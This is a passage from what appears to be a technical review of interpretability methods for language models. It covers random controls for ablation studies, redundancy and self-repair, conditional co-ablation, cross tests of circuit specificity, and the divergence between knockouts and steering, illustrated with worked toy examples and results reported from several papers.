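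The original circuit was required to do more damage than at least 90% of all such random circuits. To establish this at the usual 5% level, it had to do more damage than at least 96 of the 100 circuits drawn. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came only from connections outside the original, which tests whether a circuit's connections matter more than the rest of the model's. A circuit for completing Python documentation failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and could share connections with the original, which tests whether a circuit does more damage than most circuits of its size.

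Even when a circuit passed the test, the result needed careful interpretation. On two GPT-2 small tasks, naming the person who receives something and completing a year, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This happened when the knockout replaced the original activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, but not when it replaced them with zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

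Shi and colleagues also tested whether each circuit needed all of its connections. They added a random path to the circuit, assumed that it was useless, and recorded how much the result changed when they removed one of the path's connections. If removing one of the circuit's own connections changed the result no more than that, the connection was probably unnecessary. After a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested, they found unnecessary connections in both GPT-2 circuits. They could remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit and about half from the years circuit with little change in how well the circuits matched the model.

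### The same method on a network with random weights

All these controls come from the trained model, so they cannot show whether the method would also produce a positive result on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes running the entire analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The p-value has the same form as before, but $B$ is now the number of randomised networks and $k$ is the number of them that score at least as high as the trained one.

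The paper demonstrates this with probes rather than knockouts. Probes trained on the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Random layers preserve information about the words, which a probe can pick up. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

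Researchers can also randomise only part of the network to answer a narrower question. The paper's experiment on Pythia-160m kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything after them. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variance from the token vectors alone and about 38% after the last random layer. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random layers, which suggests that the model adds geographical information to what the token vectors already contain.

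In a knockout study, the researcher would have to repeat the selection of components on every randomised network. The heads of an untrained network also have fixed weights, so their effects probably differ in ways that new prompts reproduce. If so, the top five would beat random sets from the same network with a p-value of 0.001, just as in GPT-2 small. Comparing the size of the effect across networks would show whether 0.412 nats is more than an untrained network produces, which a comparison with random heads cannot show. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. Passing it would show that the result depends on what the network has learned, but several incompatible explanations of the trained model could still fit the data equally well.

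## When a small effect misleads: redundancy and self-repair

Removing the target component sometimes changes the output no more than removing random components does. The model may not use the target, but the result looks the same if another component can do the same job or if later layers compensate for the loss.

### Three small networks in which a knockout shows nothing

Suppose two components have activations $a = b = 1$, and a later neuron computes $y = \max(a, b)$, so the output is 1. Setting either activation to zero leaves the output at 1, so each single knockout has an effect of 0. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0, an effect of 1. More prompts or more random draws would not change the single-knockout results, because those effects really are zero.

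A backup component can also make single knockouts show no effect. Let $y = a + b$, where $a$ is normally 1, and $b$ is 0 when $a$ is 1 but becomes 1 when $a$ is 0. In the intact network, $a$ supplies the whole output. Removing $a$ activates $b$, so the output stays at 1. Removing only $b$ changes nothing because $b$ was already 0. For the same reason, activations recorded from the intact network would not reveal the backup.

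In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) contrast such a backup with erasure, in which a later component cancels an earlier one. If the earlier component outputs $a$ and the later one outputs $b = -a$, their sum $a + b$ is 0 unless someone removes $b$ alone.

| Network | Intact output | Without $a$ | Without $b$ | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair, $y = \max(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
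| Backup, $b$ active only without $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure, $b = -a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing $a$ has no effect in any of the three networks, even though $a$ is enough to produce the output in the first and adds to it in the last two.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed the same structures, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their work to neural networks. In David Lewis's 1973 account, one event causally depends on another if both happen and the first would not have happened without the second. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. If either of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so its breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to the redundant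 pair.

If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers alone breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. This is called preemption, and it corresponds to the case of a backup component.

Lewis accepted that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. A knockout tests for dependence. If removing a component changes the output, the output depends on that component for the prompts tested. If the output doesn't change, the component may be idle, redundant or backed up, and a single knockout doesn't show which.

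How much this matters in practice depends on how common redundancy is. Mueller notes that researchers can often delete a large share of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss of performance, but says that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same word, their effects usually add up, so each one's contribution is measurable. Researchers had found preemption, in the form of backup heads. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the first component there and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup restores only part of the loss, but if it restores all of it, as in the table, single ablations find neither component.

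Components whose effects simply add up can also look redundant when the effect is measured in probability. Suppose two components each add 4 to the logit of the correct answer, and only one other word is possible, with a logit of 0. The answer has a probability of 0.9997 with both components, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing either component lowers the probability by only 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.5. The logit difference falls by 4 when one is removed and by 8 when both are, so there is no redundancy in logits. The logit difference is therefore worth checking before concluding that two components duplicate each other.

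Mueller recommends two further tests. The first is to give the component a high activation on prompts where it is normally inactive. In the redundant pair, starting from $a = b = 0$ and setting $a$ to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, which shows that $a$ can produce the output. The second is to measure the effect on a later component instead of the output. Mueller did this for Pythia-70M, where a previous analysis of how the model continues numbered lists had found a latent for "next item in a sequence" but not what activates it. When Mueller used the same search but measured effects on that latent's activation, it found earlier latents for particular numbers, for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences.

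An effect on a later component may not reach the output, even if the output depends on that component. In Mueller's example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen.

### Self-repair in whole layers

By 2022, researchers studying how GPT-2 small predicts the name of a recipient had found backup heads. They suspected that training with dropout had made the model robust to missing activations. McGrath and colleagues then found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

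They compared two measures for every layer on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much a layer's output vector adds to the logit of the model's top token through the final matrix, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit after resample ablation of the layer, with later layers free to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because the ablation also removes information that later layers would use, which should make the total effect at least as large.

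Later layers accounted for the difference. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added more to the top token's logit than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLP blocks also contributed, through erasure (the last row of the table). They lower the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing.

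In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablations still had an effect, but it was much smaller than the direct effect suggested. McGrath and colleagues concluded that important components may be the most robust to ablation. If so, self-repair reduces the target's effect more than that of random controls, and the comparison understates the difference between them.

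### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads, a less drastic edit than removing a whole attention layer. They used ordinary text from the models' training data, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, rather than the narrower set of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

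Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. For the same head, there was almost no repair on some tokens, while on others the repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" could be right.

Part of the repair needs no other component to respond at all. Before the final matrix, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and all remaining contributions grow. If nothing else changes, the change in the correct token's logit $\ell$ is

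$$\Delta \ell = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head that directly contributes 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value during the knockout.

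Another part of self-repair comes from erasure, in which later neurons subtract some of what a head adds. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied between tokens. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

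Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair did only limited damage to circuit research, because a few components matter far more than the rest and can still be detected even if repair hides part of their effect. They were more worried about borderline components, which a study may wrongly include or exclude when the amount of repair varies. A target whose effect is slightly above or below that of its random controls is borderline in this way.

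### Measuring a component again after removing another

A single knockout cannot reveal a perfect backup, but knocking out the backup after removing the primary component can. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a search method. It starts from a set $S$ of components that researchers already consider important, and scores every other component $u$ as follows.

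1. Remove $u$ from the intact model and measure the change in the logits.
2. Remove $S$, and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Remove $u$ as well and measure the change from that baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

With $z$ for the logits and subscripts for what is missing, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{S} - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

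where $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. For small changes from the intact model this is twice the KL divergence. In both the redundant pair and the backup network, removing $b$ has no effect while $a$ is present and an effect of 1 once $a$ is gone. An irrelevant component scores zero, and so does an important one whose effect is the same in both conditions.

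Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small and the names task, for which earlier researchers had identified three primary heads and eight backups. Removing the three primary heads lowered the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

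The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The best score computed only on the intact model did so 67% of the time, and measuring the heads only after removing the primary heads did so 77% of the time. To check that the result was specific to the primary heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary set in damage, change in output and depth. When they removed these sets instead, the score ranked the backup higher 40% of the time. General disturbance of the model therefore does not explain why the backups became important.

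They then tested whether the heads they found carried out the repair. After removing the primary heads, they fixed the eight top-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same with eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a spread of 0.37 between runs. Holding the normalisation divisor fixed improved the ranking, so rescaling does not account for the backups either.

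The evidence from other settings is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests with four groups of heads, the score agreed in direction with the repair that individual heads carried, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, the selected heads completed a partial circuit better than random heads did, but in only five did they do better than the next heads of the same known type.

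The method also depends on the choice of $S$. If three components are redundant, with $y = \max(a, b, c)$, then removing $a$ does not make $b$ important, because $c$ is still there. The importance of any one of them shows only when $S$ contains the other two.

### Backups that switch on and counterweights that were always there

Erasure shows that a knockout can have a small effect even when the model doesn't react to the damage, although the term "self-repair" suggests a reaction. A single deletion can't show whether another component switches on when the deleted one disappears or responds steadily to it all the time. To tell these cases apart, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) changed activations by varying amounts in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

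They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons from their ordinary activation ($\lambda = 1$), through the midpoint between the two statements ($\lambda = 0$), to the value from the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. A straight line described most components well:

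$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning they contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the correct verdict by 2.1 while the core was intact and supported it by 3.9 once they had reversed the core's signal strongly enough. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the values halfway between with a typical error of 9% of the component's range, whereas a component that switches on would stay flat and then jump.

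In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the names task followed the same law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is mostly the release of a constant opposition. This explains the neurons they studied well, but they chose those neurons because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other components. A negative slope also doesn't imply opposition in the intact model, since a positive $\mathrm{own}_r$ can outweigh it. For instance, the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small directly supported the correct name even before anyone removed the primary heads. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response here, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's data, which came from heads and general text.

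Repair also changes as more components are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve earlier information from Pythia-410M, one after another. Backup heads responded more strongly, while heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less and less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left, so reducing it further could offset little additional damage.

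### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Copying a component's activation from another prompt (patching) can reverse a model's decision even when removing the component (ablation) does not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that this can happen without self-repair. In its simplified model, components add their contributions to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts. Ablation changes it by the component's contribution on the current prompt alone, so either change can be large while the other is small.

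If three components each contribute 1 to a score on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and a constant adds 0.5 to the total on each prompt, the score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B.

| Change on prompt B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
| Patch one component from A | 0.5 | A |
| Remove one component | −0.5 | B |
| Remove all three | 0.5 | A |

Ablating a single component never reverses the decision, although patching one always does. Each ablation still moves the score by 0.5, so a continuous measure would detect the component even though accuracy would not. Similarly, in a small trained transformer, patching one MLP output reversed the answer in 85% of cases, while ablating the weights that produce it left 57% of answers correct.

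The theory also describes what happens when an ablation removes everything that separates two prompts. Suppose their scores are 3 and −1, and the removed components contributed +2 and −2. Both scores become 1, the average of the original two. The model now gives the first prompt's answer to both prompts, so it is still right on the first but wrong on the second. Someone who tested only prompts of the first kind and counted correct answers would see no effect.

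These exact conditions rarely hold in trained networks, where removing one component changes what others compute. One small transformer was given prompts in two formats, A and B. Removing a single attention head made the model give one particular wrong answer on 93% of format A prompts, while it remained right on 96% of format B prompts. Removing the MLP block of the same layer as well restored correct answers on 99.7% of format A prompts but caused a systematic error on 97.7% of format B prompts.

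Across 39 such ablations, the theory's predictions became less accurate as the interactions between components grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cutoff on interaction size that perfectly separated good from bad predictions in the first 14 ablations failed to do so across all 39. Researchers can therefore treat large interactions as a sign that a prediction may be inaccurate, but they can't use a cutoff to confirm that a prediction is good.

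### Requiring that every combination be removable

Another line of research includes joint removal in its definition of an unimportant part. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) split a network's weight matrices into sums of simple matrices called subcomponents. They call a group of subcomponents unimportant on an input only if removing any selection of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Testing every selection is impossible, so during training their method multiplies each unimportant subcomponent by a random number between 0 and 1 and penalises changes in the output. They tried it only on toy models.

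This demand is stricter than testing parts one at a time, and also stricter than removing all supposedly unimportant parts together.

| Pair of components | Remove either one | Remove both | Unimportant as a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant, $\max(1, 1)$ | No change | Output changes | No |
| Cancelling, $+2$ and $-2$ | Output changes | No change | No |
| Idle | No change | No change | Yes |

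When two components are redundant, a method may count one as important and the other as unimportant, but the definition does not specify which.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed it into about 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token. They added an adversary to the training that uses gradients to search for the most harmful combination of removals. They argue that without such a test, a decomposition could have a separate part for every training example and reproduce the outputs perfectly while revealing nothing about how the model works.

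The adversary could change only the subcomponents that the method had classed as unimportant. The result holds when the adversary's search is weak but not when it is strong.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Removing some combinations of "unimportant" parts changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness to such removals but don't consider complete robustness desirable, because someone who searches hard enough can exploit tiny interference from many parts that play no real role. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals researchers are likely to perform, and leave the exact standard open.

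Removing two parts together can also show that they are not redundant. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The single removals lowered the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.86 and 1.32, and the joint removal lowered them by 3.22, close to the sum of the two.

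### What joint knockouts cost

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A single MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has almost 103 million pairs of neurons, and even 20 components have more than a million possible combinations. Conditional co-ablation avoids testing most of these combinations by fixing one set in advance. With three heads removed from GPT-2 small, it needs 284 measurements, two for each of the other 141 heads and two shared baselines. Mueller suggests greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set. But in the redundant pair, each component has zero effect when removed alone, so greedy search has no basis for choosing the first one.

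Testing many combinations also makes chance findings more likely. A Bonferroni correction for all pairs of heads would require at least 205,919 random draws for each pair.

Removing more components does more damage whatever they are, so harm from a joint knockout is weak evidence about the components removed. A more useful test compares the set's interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, with the interactions of random sets of the same size. For the redundant pair, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. KL divergence is a poor measure of interaction because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the logit change. If two components shift the logits in exactly the same way, removing both produces four times the KL divergence of removing either one, and so twice the sum of the single effects, even though their effects on the logits only add.

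## When a large effect misleads: general damage and the test for specificity

Suppose that knocking out a neuron labelled "city names" makes "France" much less likely after "Paris is the capital of", and that no random control has nearly as large an effect. The model then depends on the neuron for this prediction. But the model may depend on the neuron just as much for adding numbers or closing brackets, in which case the label is wrong or at least incomplete.

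Some components matter everywhere because they do something that nearly all predictions need. Others seem to matter because removing them gives later layers activations unlike those in training. A change in an early layer can affect many later ones. In *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026), multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, while changing poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. According to the paper, this is because every layer after layer 8 works with the altered stream, whereas the model has finished the arithmetic before layer 21. Early components can therefore look important for almost any task. A layer-matched control corrects for this only if the random components disturb the later layers as much as the target does.

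### The cross test

A test of specificity needs at least two components and two tasks. Researchers knock out component A and measure performance on tasks A and B, then do the same for component B. In this invented example, each cell gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Removed | Naming capitals | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| A, labelled "capital cities" | 40 | 38 |
| B, labelled "addition" | 5 | 35 |
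| Random components, average | 3 | 4 |

Removing either component does roughly ten times as much damage to its own task as removing a random component, so someone who tested each one only on its own task would accept both labels. The full table supports only B's label, because removing B lowers the score by 30 points more on addition than on capitals, while for A the difference is 2 points. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about brain injuries, and call it a double dissociation when each of two injuries impairs a different ability and spares the other.

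A claim about one component should be checked against its row of the table, not just a column. In the capitals column, removing A does far more damage than removing B, which seems to support A's label, but only A's row shows that removing it also harms addition. When averaged over all components and tasks, rows and columns give the same result, because both calculations take the average of the cells where component and task match and subtract the average of the cells where they don't. Here that gives 37.5 − 21.5 = 16 points.

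Some tasks are more easily disrupted by any damage than others. Suppose removing random components lowers the score by 20 points on one task and 2 on another, while removing a particular component lowers it by 30 and 12. That component's effect exceeds the random controls by 10 points on both tasks, so the 18-point difference between its two effects is not evidence that it is specific to the first task. A test of specificity should therefore compare the difference between tasks with the same difference for random sets. Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small failed this comparison, although removing them affected copying more than removing any of the random sets did.

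### Circuits that matter for every task

Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran the cross test on six tasks and five models. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", naming the person who receives something, picking the colour of an object described in the prompt, and answering an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3 4B.

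For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used gradients to estimate how much every unit influenced the correct answer, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that were in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, and once with single MLP neurons. A model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but more than 229,000 neurons. They also compared two gradient methods. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, and RelP changes the rules for computing the gradient in the backward pass.

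They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts. As a control they removed random units from outside the circuit, in the same number and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Their measure of necessity is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{without control}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{without circuit})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact})}.$$

If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 60% without the control units and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. A task's specificity gap is the accuracy loss from removing its own circuit minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives averages over all models and tasks.

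| Units | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Removing the EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks did far more damage than removing random units. But removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. For RelP circuits this gap was 5.4 points, but almost all of it came from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points. In the other three models it was within about one point of zero.

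Knocking out the circuits found for different tasks harms the same tasks because the circuits share many units. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had, on average, 56% of their combined units in common. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had only 23% in common, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Gemma 2 2B is an extreme case, because its addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads. Without those blocks, the model can probably do very little of anything. Only two blocks remain for a random control that should contain 24, so the necessity score has no properly matched control. The specificity gap doesn't use the random control, and it was also small in less extreme cases. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up between half and three quarters of each circuit, and the EAP-IG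 gaps were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific parts within the circuits of heads and blocks. For every pair of tasks, they separated the units shared by both circuits from those in only one, this time counting only units that were selected on every prompt. Removing the shared units did the most damage on five of the six tasks. Removing the units exclusive to one task usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception: removing its exclusive units reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

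In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits included the same 17 units, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of these heads sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to the digits in an addition problem and to the names in the recipient task. This second head may well do something useful in each task, but calling it an "addition head" would be misleading because its role isn't specific to addition.

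Neuron circuits passed the cross test but were inconsistent across examples. With EAP-IG, the task circuit typically covered 88.6% of the heads and blocks that ranked highly on a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons that did. Removing the recipient task's neuron circuit did not change accuracy on that task. An experiment with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 latents common to at least half of the recipient prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the common latents encode the sentence template, and that those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

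The specificity gap also depends on how many neurons are removed. When circuits included the top 30% of neurons on each prompt instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. The experiments did not cover multi-step tasks or models above 4 billion parameters, and larger models may divide computation differently.

### Separating visual heads from general damage

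Kadir and Sonntag's study of attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B shows how hard it can be to rule out general damage. The 12 versions of their attention score differed in the type of question, the type of picture, and the tokens whose attention was counted. Each question was about a strip of six comic panels or six photographs, and either gave a picture's position or described its content, as in "Find the truck." The score counted attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the generated answer.

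These details strongly affected which heads ranked in the top 100. Switching between comics and photographs typically left 84 of those heads in the list, changing the question left 55, and changing the tokens left 49. The lists from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common.

The masking test takes the loss on a matched image, which shows the correct answer, and subtracts the loss on a mismatched image, which is unrelated, so that harm common to both should cancel. But the mismatched images showed none of the four options, so the intact model could only guess. It gave the nominally correct option an average probability of 0.217, which damage couldn't lower by much. In all 12 settings, the average loss on mismatched images was within 0.013 of zero, so the subtraction removed almost nothing.

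Kadir and Sonntag recognised this and added other controls. They masked heads that seemed likely to cause general damage, as well as the heads that attend most to images.

| Heads cut off from the image | Matched loss minus mismatched loss |
|---|---|
| 100 heads found from question tokens ("Find the truck", photographs) | 0.125 |
| 100 heads that attend most to the first token | 0.007 |
| 100 heads that attend most to text | 0.005 |
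| All 96 heads of three adjacent layers | −0.001 |
| 200 random heads | 0.020 |
| 400 random heads | 0.025 |
| 100 heads that attend most to images | −0.002 |

Cutting off four times as many random heads did a fifth of the damage. The last row shows that a head can attend strongly to images without the model depending on that attention. The researchers also drew random heads from the same layers that attend to images roughly as much as the selected ones. The match was imperfect because few other heads attend to images that much. Every set found from question tokens had a larger effect than all 20 of these controls, but no set found from the last token did.

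Their best safeguard used grids of four photographs. They hid one photograph at a time from the selected heads, either the one with the answer or another one. Both edits blocked an equal area from the same heads on the same question, and both left the model room to get worse, so general damage should cancel out in the comparison. For sets found from question or answer tokens, hiding the answer's photograph lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.18 to 0.38 more than hiding another one did, where the largest possible difference was about 0.72. For sets found from the last token, the difference was at most 0.007. This supports the claim that the heads found from question or answer tokens carry information from the part of the image that the question is about.

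### Why necessity and steering can come apart

In the steering test, none of the 12 sets of these same heads moved the answer significantly further towards the chosen part of the image than layer-matched random sets did, and two moved it away on average. When the controls were also matched on image attention, four sets moved the answer further than all 20 random draws, but those controls varied as widely as the layer-matched ones.

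A component can be necessary without being a good place to steer, and the reverse. Suppose the sign of a score $y$ decides between two answers, with

$$y = g\,c + s.$$

Here $c$ is +1 or −1 depending on the prompt, $g$ is always 1, and $s$ is normally 0. Setting $g$ to zero stops the model from distinguishing the prompts, so $g$ is necessary, but doubling it never changes which answer wins. Removing $s$ has no effect, but setting it to 5 or −5 forces one answer or the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that steering with SAE directions may bypass the earlier computation that normally produces the feature. A successful steering experiment therefore shows what the later layers do with a signal that the intact model may never produce.

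Kadir and Sonntag's result probably also depends on how hard they steered. They added 10,000 to the head's attention scores for the chosen region before the softmax. This sends practically all of the head's attention there and away from the question, whereas masking leaves its attention to text in place. That difference could explain why random sets had large and erratic effects under steering and almost none under masking. In a pilot experiment with a steering strength of 3, the two sets found from question tokens using questions like "Find the truck" scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random controls averaged −0.10 and 0.20. The pilot used only five random sets for each, so the p-value could not fall below 1/6.

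In other cases, knockouts and steering agree. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that adding a direction produced a behaviour, and that removing the same direction at all 80 layers of the model eliminated most of that behaviour. Removing a random direction also changed the output, altering the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half of the test and 44 of 50 in the other, but it left the behaviour in place. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) chose which heads to steer in vision-language models by testing which were necessary. It took the smallest set of heads whose removal eliminated at least 90% of the behaviour, provided that removing every larger set did so too. Checking the larger sets was useful because removing more heads sometimes restored part of the behaviour.

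### Testing the mistakes that a label predicts

We can often tell from a component's label what should go wrong when it is knocked out. Checking for that specific error is a more direct test than comparing total damage on two tasks. If a latent stands for "the recipient is Mary", removing it should lower the model's preference for "Mary" when Mary is the answer, without affecting other names. The name latents of GPT-2 small in *From Correlation to Cause* behaved this way.

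However, the lack of effect on other prompts is expected, because removing a latent can't do any harm where it is inactive. The latent for "Sid" was about 320 times as active when Sid received the object as when Sid gave it away, so its lack of effect on other prompts adds nothing to what we already knew from its label. The loss on its own prompts is informative, and it was just 0.34 logits, about half the average. The latent for "Jane" was less selective, with a ratio of 19, but removing it caused a loss of 1.16 logits. Across the ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few latents, that could be chance (p is about 0.09), but it gives no reason to expect the most selective latent to matter most.

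The effects also depended on the prompts' wording. When the prompts were changed from "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" to a form like "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to", the latents remained strongly active, but the average loss from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A test on only one sentence template would have overstated how much the model relies on these latents.

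To test whether the damage is specific, a researcher also needs prompts on which the latent is active but removing it should not hurt performance if its label is right. For a "city names" latent, these could be prompts that mention Paris and then ask for a sum. If removing the latent lowers the probability of the correct sum, the damage is at least partly general.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, examined the wrong answers themselves. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked SAE latents in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together over a prompt, and discarded latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Some of the resulting small groups seemed to represent a concept, such as China, and others a relation, such as "capital city of". They removed these groups one at a time while the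 model completed a sentence about China's capital.

| Group removed | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Beijing (97%) |
| China | Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%), Rome (9.5%) |
| Capital city | the (12%), China (6.7%), Beijing (6.4%) |

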